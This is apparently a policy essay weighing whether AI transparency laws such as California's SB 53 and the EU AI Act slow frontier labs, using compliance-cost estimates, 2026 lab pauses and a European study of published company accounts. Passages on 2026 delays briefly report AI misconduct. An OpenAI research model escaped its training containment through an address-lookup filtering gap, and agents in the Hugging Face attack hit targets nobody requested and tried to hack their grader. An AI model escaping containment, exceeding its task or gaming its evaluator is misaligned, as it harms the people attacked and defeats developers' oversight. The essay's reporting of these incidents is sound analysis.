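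The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus. This law postponed most duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software used in hiring or credit decisions, to December 2027 or August 2028. It did not change the duties for general-purpose models or their dates. In the chapter on models, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed only a paragraph on how the Commission assesses codes of practice. DLA Piper (2026) also lists the rules for general-purpose models among those that remain in place.

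The preamble to the Omnibus attributes the AI Act's "compliance burden that is heavier than expected" to late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments, both of which concern high-risk systems. Critics of the Act could quote this passage, but it does not address the cost of the duties for general-purpose models.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office broader powers over products, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own model. A lab that sells both models and products may therefore deal with one regulator for most of its business instead of several national ones, which could save it some work.

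### Who signed the Code, and who refused

About 26 companies had signed the Code by 1 August 2025, according to Kroet (2025). A year later, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, without explaining the lower number. The 21 include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Meta did not sign the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

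Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty, went far beyond the Act and would hold back the development of frontier models in Europe. xAI supported the safety chapter but said the other parts would harm innovation, and called the copyright provisions an overreach. It thus accepted the chapter with the most prescriptive rules and rejected the one that mainly requires documentation, which suggests that disclosure is not always the lighter burden.

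In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause parts of the AI Act, including the duties on models, for two years. The Commission refused. Mistral signed the Code anyway, and the pause that companies later won through the Omnibus covered only high-risk systems. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the American government had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code.

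The Commission's main reply is that clear rules help companies. Its vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that legal certainty lets developers "innovate with confidence", according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. The Commission also says that signing the Code reduces paperwork. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), it promised that enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they follow the Code. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

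This only partly answers the complaints, because a clear rule can still take a lot of work to follow. The certainty is also incomplete. The Omnibus confirms that following a code does not create a legal presumption of compliance, so the Commission could still find that a signatory that kept every promise in the Code had broken the Act.

The signatures also don't show that the duties are a small burden. Labs that don't sign must still obey the law, so signing shows only that a lab thought the Code was easier or safer than the alternatives. Meta may have refused to sign because it judged the Code too burdensome, or because it wanted to stay free to argue about what the law requires.

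### What the duties cost

The Commission's 2021 assessment of the AI Act's costs gives figures for high-risk applications. It could not cover the model duties, because legislators added them during later negotiations. The Commission's newer claims about models include no estimates in hours or euros. For example, its *General FAQ* says that the "vast majority" of developers can build on existing models "without excessive regulatory burden". That may well be true, but it concerns companies that adapt models, not the labs that train them.

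A rough calculation at least shows who could afford the duties. Suppose that full compliance keeps 30 people busy all year and that each costs $500,000. These are guesses, and probably high ones for work that a lab would not have done anyway. The total is $15 million a year:

| Annual revenue | Share spent on compliance |
|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.15% |
| $500 million | 3% |
| $100 million | 15% |

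The cost would hardly affect the first company. The third might decide not to train a model above the threshold, or not to sell it in Europe. Samwald and colleagues say small and medium-sized firms should have simpler ways to comply. That could help, but the risk tests are hard to scale down because a dangerous model needs much the same testing whoever built it.

As in New York, the effect on pace depends less on this cost than on how much of the work researchers have to do. Some of the European tests may also be useful to them, since finding a weakness in a model is partly research.

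### Models and features that reached Europe late

Critics often point to products that Europeans had to wait for. Four well-known cases from 2025 involve several different laws.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Company's explanation | Area of law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Arrived in spring 2025, about five months after the American launch | The Digital Markets Act, which makes the largest platforms open their products to rivals | Competition |
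| Meta AI assistant | Arrived in March 2025, after Meta paused the launch in June 2024 | A request from Ireland's data protection regulator about training on users' posts | Privacy |
| Meta's Llama 4 models | The licence of April 2025 withheld rights from people and companies based in the EU | None in the licence; in 2024 Meta had called European regulation unpredictable when it held back similar models | Unclear |
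| Live Translation on Apple's AirPods | Arrived in December 2025, three months late | The Digital Markets Act | Competition |

Neither company specifically blamed the AI Act's model duties for any of these delays, and three of the four delays began before those duties took effect. Neither company cited copyright law either. Their explanations may be partly tactical, since both were in disputes with European regulators at the time, but a company that wanted to attack the AI Act would have had little reason to blame a different law.

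Politicians mix these laws together too. Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine for Google. That fine was also for breaching the Digital Markets Act.

Even if the AI Act did delay a model's release in the EU, that would be weak evidence of slower AI development, because the model would already exist and the lab could use it for its own research. The lab could also sell it elsewhere in the meantime, since the Act's duties depend on "placing on the market", which the Act defines as first making a model available in the EU.

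A lab that releases a model two months late in Europe loses some income. If Europe normally provides a fifth of its revenue, the delay affects at most about 3 percent of that year's revenue, since two months is a sixth of the year. The real loss would be smaller because many customers would keep paying for the previous model. The loss would slow research only if the lab was short of money for chips or staff.

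The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it barely applies to a model that a lab never offers in Europe. The exclusion is less clear for models that a lab plans to sell there. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development, and the Commission expects providers to notify it while they are still developing the model. The lighter tests that the Code requires during training could therefore take up researchers' time before the lab releases the model.

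Comparing European and American release dates can miss delays caused by the Act. Suppose the European risk assessment takes ten extra days. If a lab releases in America first, the ten-day gap is visible, but customers outside Europe did not have to wait. A lab that prefers to launch everywhere at once may instead hold back the whole release by ten days, which affects more customers but leaves no gap between the dates. Detecting that delay would require knowing the lab's internal schedule and which tests it would have run without the Act.

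## What delayed frontier labs in 2026

Outsiders can rarely tell why a lab released a model when it did. In 2026, however, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government caused several delays that became public, most with a stated reason. None of those reasons was a disclosure requirement. The delays are still useful for judging how much paperwork could slow a lab, because they show how long a serious interruption lasts and how much it slows research.

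| Delay | Who decided | Reason or legal basis | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of two Anthropic models | US Commerce Department | Export controls | Availability of the models | 12 June to 1 July |
| OpenAI's August pause | OpenAI | Possible "critical" hacking ability, and safeguards that needed strengthening | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run |
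| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI | A model got onto the internet | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Poor results in alignment tests | A release planned for October | Permanent, but a successor came out in November |
| Anthropic's training delay | Anthropic | A higher standard for security and alignment | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

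### A government order and a failed test

The only delay imposed by a government came from the Commerce Department. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes how the department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models were available again 19 days later. Anthropic couldn't have avoided this by publishing a better report, because the order restricted the models. An order like this reduces a company's sales, but it slows research only if staff also lose access to the models or the company runs short of money.

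Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra also affected customers more directly than researchers. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the model did not meet OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November instead, so customers waited roughly two to six weeks longer for a new flagship model.

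SB 53, a disclosure law, could have contributed to that decision. It would have required OpenAI to summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments if it released the model, and a company might rather drop a model than publish a bad result. But OpenAI was already publishing system cards before SB 53, so it would probably have faced much the same embarrassment without the law.

### OpenAI's two pauses

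OpenAI's August pause affected reinforcement learning (RL), the second of the two main stages of training a model. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In RL, it attempts tasks such as writing code and learns from how well it scores.

OpenAI's interruptions began after the attack on Hugging Face in July, as the company explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a restricted way to execute code, then reviewed each job before letting it resume. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's Preparedness Framework.

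OpenAI paused RL on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned RL run was still on hold, and many other jobs couldn't resume until engineers had moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring, which continues after the pause, uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. Even so, Fortune (2026) reported on 8 September that the company had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra days earlier, about a month after the warning about its hacking ability.

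Of the delays in 2026, the August pause is the most likely to have been partly caused by a transparency law. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had committed in its Preparedness Framework to pausing development if a model reached the critical level. SB 53 makes such commitments enforceable, so OpenAI would have risked a penalty if it had continued development.

But SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is small compared with the cost of delaying a frontier lab's research for two weeks. OpenAI gave safety reasons in its announcement and didn't mention the law. A lab can also drop a commitment before it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, but it weakened that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). SB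 53 may have made OpenAI somewhat more likely to keep its commitment, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

On 20 September, an internal OpenAI research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), so OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described two changes made since the escape. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds. The company acknowledged that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

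During the September pause, OpenAI also proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that labs should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Late documentation could then delay training, which a late California transparency report can't do because it is due only at release.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's was the longest temporary delay. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had put off pretraining its next model, mainly to improve its alignment and protect its weights from theft. He said no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. He considered a six-week delay very substantial, because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

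Outsiders can't tell how much research the delay displaced. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway, in which case the delay would have slowed it very little. Another pointed out that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from improving capabilities to safety work, which could slow it more than a late training run.

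### How six weeks becomes two or three days

Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days because the company's other research would continue. Researchers can still run experiments and improve their methods with existing models, then apply what they learn to the delayed run when it starts.

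The main loss is that they have to work for six weeks without the help of the new model. A simplified calculation shows why this might cost so little. Suppose research goes *g* times as fast with the new model as with the old one. In a wait of *T* days, the lab does work that would have taken *T*/*g* days with the new model, so

- time lost = *T* × (1 − 1/*g*)

If the new model makes research 6 percent faster, *g* is 1.06, and a 42-day wait delays research by about two and a half days. If it makes research 20 percent faster, the same wait delays research by seven days. These speeds are illustrative, and the forecasters' own model is much more detailed, but its result also depends on how much better the new model is than the one it would have replaced.

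Waiting periods work differently because they apply to every new model. Amodei proposed that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. His estimate assumes the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, an assumption he calls generous.

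Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to predict when superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would arrive. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The one-off delay of a training run lost most of its effect, but the repeated waits delayed progress by more than twice the length of a single wait.

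In the formula, *g* is 2 if AI is doing most of the research and each new model doubles the pace of that work. A 14-day wait then delays progress by seven days, and the same wait for five successive models would delay it by 35 days. The delay from each wait grows as models contribute more to research.

All these estimates are forecasts about AI systems that don't exist yet, so nobody can check them against real results. They also assume that AI will greatly accelerate its own development. If it doesn't, the new model is less useful for research, and waiting for it slows progress even less. A delay could still postpone the abilities that come from the training run.

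### What the estimate implies for paperwork

In California, a late transparency report delays only a model's release. Researchers don't have to wait, so *T* in the formula is zero.

A document that delayed internal use would have more effect. If a lab produced six models a year and waited a week for the paperwork on each before using it internally, it would lose a little over two days of research a year with *g* at 1.06, and 21 days with *g* at 2. AB 1, the California bill that would require a risk assessment before internal use, could cause such a wait if labs couldn't finish the assessment before training ended.

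Paperwork that occupies researchers can slow progress without delaying any particular model. The four weeks lost in the near-worst case for New York's law are roughly ten times the modelled effect of Anthropic's six-week delay, because the paperwork in that case slows the research itself. The length of a model's delay can therefore be a poor guide to how much a rule slows progress, which depends more on whether researchers can keep working.

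OpenAI's pauses may have slowed progress more than Anthropic's delay for the same reason, even though they were shorter. Researchers couldn't run some of their experiments, so part of the research stopped as well. If OpenAI's progress depended entirely on the work it suspended in September, it lost up to 11 days. The real loss was probably smaller, since staff could work on other things.

### How fast AI moved in SB 53's first year

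SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and OpenAI has since published an unusually direct record of its progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed how well the 13 models predicted the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Two straight lines fitted the results best, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast.

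That doesn't mean AI became useful seven times faster. Loss doesn't measure what a model learns from RL, as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about equal losses but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, largely because of RL. According to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), an AI-written Swedish news summary, METR itself noted in December that two broader capability measures don't show the same break.

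The break may also be specific to OpenAI. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, part of the acceleration was OpenAI catching up.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI's contribution to research accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up.

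These figures make it very hard to argue that SB 53 caused a large slowdown. If the law had halved OpenAI's pretraining progress, then without the law, loss would have fallen about 14 times faster than it did before 2026, and nothing suggests that OpenAI was on course for that.

A small effect is much harder to exclude. If loss would have fallen by 0.160 a year without SB 53, instead of 0.156, the law slowed progress by 2.5 percent, or about nine days a year. Nobody could detect that from a handful of models, because nobody knows the rate without the law to anywhere near that precision. Pretraining loss also wouldn't reflect a delay that affected only RL, such as OpenAI's August pause, or only the release of a finished model. The record therefore can't establish that disclosure caused no delay.

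### Did disclosed incidents lead to the pauses?

Disclosure could also slow AI progress indirectly if news of an incident led the public, staff or politicians to demand a pause. This happened in 2026 only if a disclosure came before a pause and influenced the decision to pause.

Public disclosure can't explain OpenAI's September pause, which began on the day of the escape, before OpenAI had published its report. Its July restrictions also came immediately after the attack on Hugging Face. In both cases the company reacted to what it had found in its own systems, and would have had the same reason to act even if the public had never found out.

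The reason for the August pause is less clear, since the pause came weeks after OpenAI had revealed the Hugging Face attack. According to Fortune, the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but that the attack had underlined the urgency. A company might not want to admit giving in to public pressure, but the evidence about Astra and OpenAI's commitment to pause were good reasons to stop even without such pressure.

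Labs were also under pressure that had little to do with incident reports. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. They said they were concerned that companies were close to automating AI research. By September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was discussing a voluntary pause with rival labs. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) links these discussions to warnings from former researchers, resignations, and the disclosed security incidents.

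The best evidence for the indirect route comes from Anthropic. In mid-August, the company still insisted that its safety measures were good enough and that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A month later, its chief executive called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). One of his two reasons was how fast AI had advanced since the summer. Ball (2026) explains in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that the other was the Hugging Face attack. The agents in that attack had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them.

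OpenAI's disclosure seems to have helped change Dario Amodei's mind, and Anthropic delayed a training run two months later. Amodei said that no incident prompted the delay, but an incident at OpenAI could have changed his general view of the risks without being the immediate reason for the November decision. The link is plausible, though he hasn't said that the delay would not have happened without the disclosure.

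SB 53 probably had little to do with this. Incident reports under the law are confidential, and it's unclear whether the Hugging Face attack required one. OpenAI seems to have chosen to tell the public. It also voluntarily informed the White House when it slowed Astra's release in August, an official there told Axios. A law that required public incident reports, as Amodei now proposes, would make this indirect route more important.

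The disclosure's effect would depend on how labs responded. A single training delay might set a lab back only a few days. But if the disclosure also helped persuade Anthropic to adopt its 14-day waits, and the company kept them up as AI took over more of the research, the eventual delay could be a month or more.

Labs have also begun to disclose information so they can slow down together. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss record partly to help labs agree on limits that none would cross until they could monitor their models well enough. He acknowledged that it "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify this. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve less than two weeks later, though no law required either company to publish these records.

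## Size thresholds and the European rules on company accounts

The labs that paused in 2026 are among the richest companies in AI, and transparency laws put their heaviest duties on the same small group. Supporters say this spares the firms that the cost could hurt. Critics say the burden will reach smaller firms anyway, and some believe the large labs want it to. Nobody has yet measured how AI disclosure affects firms of different sizes, but *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke, 2019) examines European rules that force some companies to publish their accounts and exempt smaller ones. The rules left total innovation spending in an industry roughly unchanged but shifted it towards bigger firms.

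### Where the thresholds fall

SB 53 imposes its heaviest duties only on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic had suggested a cutoff of about $100 million in revenue, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. The table assumes that exceeding either of Anthropic's figures would bring a developer under those duties, and that every developer listed has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

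| Developer | Large under SB 53? | Above Anthropic's suggested cutoffs? |
|---|---|---|
| Established lab with billions in revenue | Yes | Yes |
| Growing lab with $300 million in revenue | No | Yes |
| Research lab with almost no revenue that spends $2 billion a year | No | Yes |
| Start-up with $50 million in revenue that spends $300 million a year | No | No |
| Start-up that a large technology company controls | Yes, because affiliates' revenue counts | Unclear |
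| Bank or retailer that trains its own frontier model | Yes, if its revenue exceeds $500 million | Yes, if its revenue exceeds $100 million |

The research lab in the third row is the hardest case for California's revenue test. Investors can fund a lab for years before it sells anything, and its models could be as dangerous as anyone's. *More on SB 53*, an essay by a critic of the bill, points out that a frontier model "doesn’t become safer because a lean startup trained it". New York's original RAISE Act would have covered this lab, because it applied to developers that spent more than $100 million on computing, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. New York later replaced that threshold with California's revenue test.

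For a successful lab, the gap between $100 million and $500 million may not matter for long. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) said that Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months. At that rate, a company would grow from $100 million to $500 million in about seven and a half months. A lab that grows more slowly could spend years between the two figures and would benefit much more from the higher cutoff.

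Venture capitalists generally prefer revenue tests. Revenue at least shows that a company can pay for lawyers. Writing for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Appenzeller and Perault argue in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (2025) that tests based on computing or training costs catch start-ups that have raised a lot of money but earned little. Training costs are also hard to assign when one company trains a base model and another refines it.

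But the cutoffs they have in mind are far higher than California's. One of their examples is a Texas proposal to cover only companies with more than $100 billion in revenue. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $65 billion in August 2026, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn 2026). The Texas cutoff would therefore have exempted Anthropic, one of the leading frontier labs.

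### What smaller frontier developers still have to do

A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue still has some duties under SB 53. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires it to:

- publish the basic transparency report with each new model;
- report critical safety incidents by the same deadlines as a large developer;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk;
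- tell employees who work on critical safety incidents about their whistleblower rights, and not retaliate against them.

It doesn't have to publish a safety framework, summarize its risk assessments or run an anonymous reporting channel.

The basic report is close to what some critics of disclosure laws have proposed. In *AI Model Facts*, Perault argues that such laws hit start-ups hardest, because penalties for mistakes make it expensive to get every detail right and a start-up may not have a general counsel. Perault would accept a short fact sheet with a model's release date, supported languages, training-data cutoff and benchmark scores, the company's headquarters location, and a link to its terms of service. SB 53's basic report also requires the release date and languages, and its other items, such as a web address and the intended uses, are no harder to supply.

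The whistleblower rules could be more expensive. The state can seek civil penalties only from large developers, but an employee can sue a frontier developer of any size, and a court can make the developer pay the employee's legal fees. *More on SB 53* warns that an employee about to lose their job could claim retaliation and win an order that blocks the dismissal for months. The order would stay in force while the company appealed. The company could still dismiss the employee for unrelated conduct, and a small lab may have only a few protected employees. Such cases would probably be rare, but one could cost a start-up more than all its other duties under the law.

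### Growth, customers and later entrants

Any size threshold gives a company just below it a reason to stay there. *More on SB 53* cites French rules that begin at 50 employees, and argues that thresholds can reduce the number of firms that grow large enough to challenge incumbents. Breuer and colleagues cite a study in which some private European companies stayed small to avoid publishing their accounts, even though staying small was costly.

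SB 53 gives developers much less reason to do this. The highest chatbot estimate for New York's law was 2,810 hours, which at a lawyer's wage came to about 0.06 percent of $500 million. A company that turned away customers to avoid that cost would almost certainly lose more than it saved. Developers also get some warning, because the test uses the previous year's revenue. If a developer's 2027 revenue passes $500 million in September, the extra duties start in January 2028.

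The revenue test could affect who owns a lab or who trains a model. If a big technology company buys a small frontier developer, the developer immediately counts as large, but a minority investment that doesn't bring control leaves its status unchanged. A big company could also pay an independent start-up to train a frontier model, and then neither would have the heavier duties.

According to *More on SB 53*, about 9,100 American companies, including banks, hospital systems and retailers, had sales above $500 million in 2024. Any of them would become a large frontier developer by training a single frontier model. The essay predicts that nearly all of them will license a model instead. Licensing a model doesn't make a company a frontier developer, and adapting one probably doesn't either, since the definition depends on how much computing power the company itself has used. The threshold therefore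 discourages these companies from training frontier models, which few of them were likely to do.

Customers could make the exemption less valuable. If a bank expects a safety framework from every AI supplier because the largest suppliers now have to publish one, a small developer will have to write one too or lose the contract. There is little evidence for this. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, tells businesses that SB 53 changes what they should ask their model suppliers, but it benefits from saying so, and there are no figures on how many customers ask.

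Later entrants will find it easier to cross the computing threshold. In October 2025, the law firm WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025) noted that few companies had publicly disclosed passing 10^26 operations and that more would probably do so within a year. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) predicts that cheaper computing and continued investment will bring in more developers over time. An entrant with little revenue would have only the basic duties at first.

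Entrants may worry more that the legislature will narrow the exemption. SB 53's findings say that smaller companies' models may one day pose a catastrophic risk and that California may then need another law. *More on SB 53* advised companies in 2025 to plan as though the exemption would shrink or disappear. In December 2026, AB 1 proposed to define a large developer by research spending, which would cover heavily funded labs with no revenue.

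### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is when regulation serves the companies it is meant to control. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Sacks also blamed the company for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. He repeated the charge in August 2026. On this view, Anthropic uses fear of AI to get rules so strict that only Anthropic can easily comply.

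Amodei replied in 2025 that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its main duties, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that Anthropic sells to tens of thousands of start-ups and would gain nothing by harming them. He had also told KQED (*SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*) that "we don’t want to stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition".

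The exemption is a good answer to the claim that SB 53 protects incumbents by burdening small rivals. The incumbents' own trade groups also fought the bill, which counts against the claim. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded Anthropic as a supporter in September 2025, but most of the industry groups it listed opposed the bill or wanted it amended. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, also criticized the bill.

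A narrower version of the charge is harder to dismiss. Because Anthropic already published much of what SB 53 requires, the law may have given it a small advantage over large rivals that had published less, such as xAI or Meta, though not over start-ups. That advantage is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives, because a company that sincerely wanted safer AI might have asked for the same law.

Kahn reports that Amodei went further in his August 2026 reply, writing that the rules Anthropic proposes are meant to "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" and to help smaller ones. By then the company's proposals included audits and blocking powers, so he wasn't necessarily saying that disclosure slows anyone down. But the reply is in some tension with the older claim that transparency rules don't impede innovation. A rule can help small competitors by slowing their larger rivals only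 if it places a meaningful burden on those rivals. Smaller firms therefore gain almost nothing from being exempt from SB 53 if the law barely burdens large labs.

### How compliance costs vary with size

Sacks's charge assumes that big companies comply more cheaply than small ones. Kahn thinks this is probably true of restaurants, since large chains have economies of scale and lobbyists, but notes that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, by Trebbi and Zhang, provides better evidence by estimating the share of each firm's wage bill that goes on tasks required by regulation.

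The research, described in a Cato Institute research brief, combined a database of the tasks in each occupation with a government survey of about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. The average firm spent between 1.3 and 3.3 percent of its wage bill on compliance, depending on how broadly one defines a regulatory task. The share rose with firm size up to about 500 employees, then fell. Firms of about that size spent a share 47 percent greater than the smallest firms' and 18 percent greater than the largest firms', so the largest firms' share was still about 25 percent greater than the smallest firms'.

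This pattern doesn't fully fit either side's argument. The largest firms spent a larger share of their wages on compliance than the smallest, but the share was highest among firms that had outgrown the small-business exemptions. Those firms had to meet most of the rules but couldn't spread the fixed costs as widely as the largest firms. The Cato Institute's brief attributes the pattern to exemptions and fixed costs, and finds no sign that differences in enforcement explain it.

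The equivalent AI firm is a developer that has just passed $500 million in revenue. It must write the same framework as Google with far fewer people. If it has 500 employees who cost an average of $400,000 each, its wage bill is $200 million. Compliance that costs $283,000, the earlier figure for 2,810 hours of lawyers' time, would be 0.14 percent of that. The developer is at a disadvantage to Google on this one law, but the burden is still small compared with the 1.3 to 3.3 percent that an average firm spends on all regulation.

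These figures may understate the burden on small firms. They leave out the one-off cost of learning the rules and the fees of outside lawyers and accountants, on whom a start-up may rely more than a large company does. They also leave out any losses to a company when rivals read what it publishes. Those losses are the main subject of the European study.

### A natural experiment with company accounts

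European Union rules require companies with limited liability, including private ones, to publish their accounts. A full set contains a balance sheet, an income statement, detailed notes, and a management report on strategy, risks and research. Countries may let smaller private companies publish only a shortened balance sheet. For much of the period that Breuer and colleagues studied, the EU let countries set the exemption thresholds as high as about €4 million in assets, €8 million in sales and 50 employees, but many chose lower ones.

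Exempt companies still had to prepare full accounts for their owners, so the thresholds changed what a company had to make public but had little effect on its paperwork. This makes the study especially useful for measuring proprietary cost on its own.

Suppose one country exempts companies with fewer than 50 employees from publishing their accounts, and another exempts only those with fewer than 20. If most furniture makers have 20 to 50 employees, the second country forces many more of them to publish. If nearly all design studios have fewer than 20, both countries exempt nearly all of them. If publication discourages innovation, furniture makers should innovate less in the stricter country, while design studios should show no such gap.

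Breuer and colleagues made this kind of comparison across industries in up to 26 countries between 2000 and 2018. In simplified form, they estimated

- innovation = *b* × share of firms that must publish + country effect + industry effect + error

The country effect removes anything that affected a whole country in a given year, such as a tax change, and the industry effect removes anything that affected an industry across Europe, such as a new technology. The effect of publication is *b*.

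Fast-growing industries might also have bigger companies, which would distort the result. Breuer and colleagues therefore worked out the distribution of firm sizes in each industry across Europe as a whole, then calculated what share of those firms would exceed each country's thresholds. This way, their measure doesn't depend on how fast an industry was growing in a particular country.

The innovation data came from a large official survey. It counts a product or process as an innovation if it is new or significantly improved for the company itself, even if competitors already have it. Companies answer in confidence, so a new duty to publish accounts gave them little reason to change their answers. In the average industry, 38 percent of companies innovated by this definition, but only 6 percent applied for patents.

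| Outcome | Effect of requiring another 10 percent of an industry's firms to publish |
|---|---|
| Share of firms that innovate | Down 1.8 percentage points, about 5 percent of the average |
| Firms with innovations new to their market | Down about 6 percent |
| Firms with innovations new to their country | Down about 10 percent |
| Innovation spending by the average firm | Down about 16 percent |
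| Total innovation spending in the industry | No significant change |

The two spending results are compatible because the average is taken over firms' percentage changes, with each firm weighted equally. Suppose nine small firms spend €1 million each and one large firm spends €91 million. If each small firm cuts its spending by 20 percent and the large firm raises its own by 2 percent, total spending barely changes, but the average change across firms is a fall of about 18 percent.

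Breuer and colleagues split firms by size and found that those with 250 or more employees did not become significantly less likely to innovate, and that their total spending on innovation rose significantly. Innovations that firms developed themselves became less common, but imitations of other firms' work did not.

### Germany's enforcement reform

A second test used a change in how Germany enforced the European rules. Germany had adopted the rules in the 1980s but barely enforced them, and only 5 to 10 percent of limited-liability companies published the required accounts. In 2007, it created a central electronic register, gave the Ministry of Justice the job of enforcement and introduced escalating fines. Compliance rose above 90 percent, and the accounts of more than 900,000 companies became public for the first time.

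The reform didn't apply to businesses whose owners have unlimited liability. Breuer and colleagues therefore compared local industries with many limited-liability companies to those with few, before and after the reform. The two groups followed similar trends until 2007. Innovation spending then fell in the industries with many limited-liability companies and stayed lower through 2013, when the data end.

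Two findings count against the 2008 financial crisis as an alternative explanation. Companies in markets more affected by the reform reported fewer financing problems after it, which is hard to explain if the crisis had hit them harder. The results also held after adjusting for firms' exposure to the troubles of Commerzbank, a major German bank.

In Germany, total innovation spending within local markets also fell, unlike in the Europe-wide results. The fall was concentrated in markets with few firms, where a company could earn good profits unnoticed. A local count misses any increase by a rival elsewhere in the country, so these local falls don't show that German innovation fell overall.

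### Why larger firms gained

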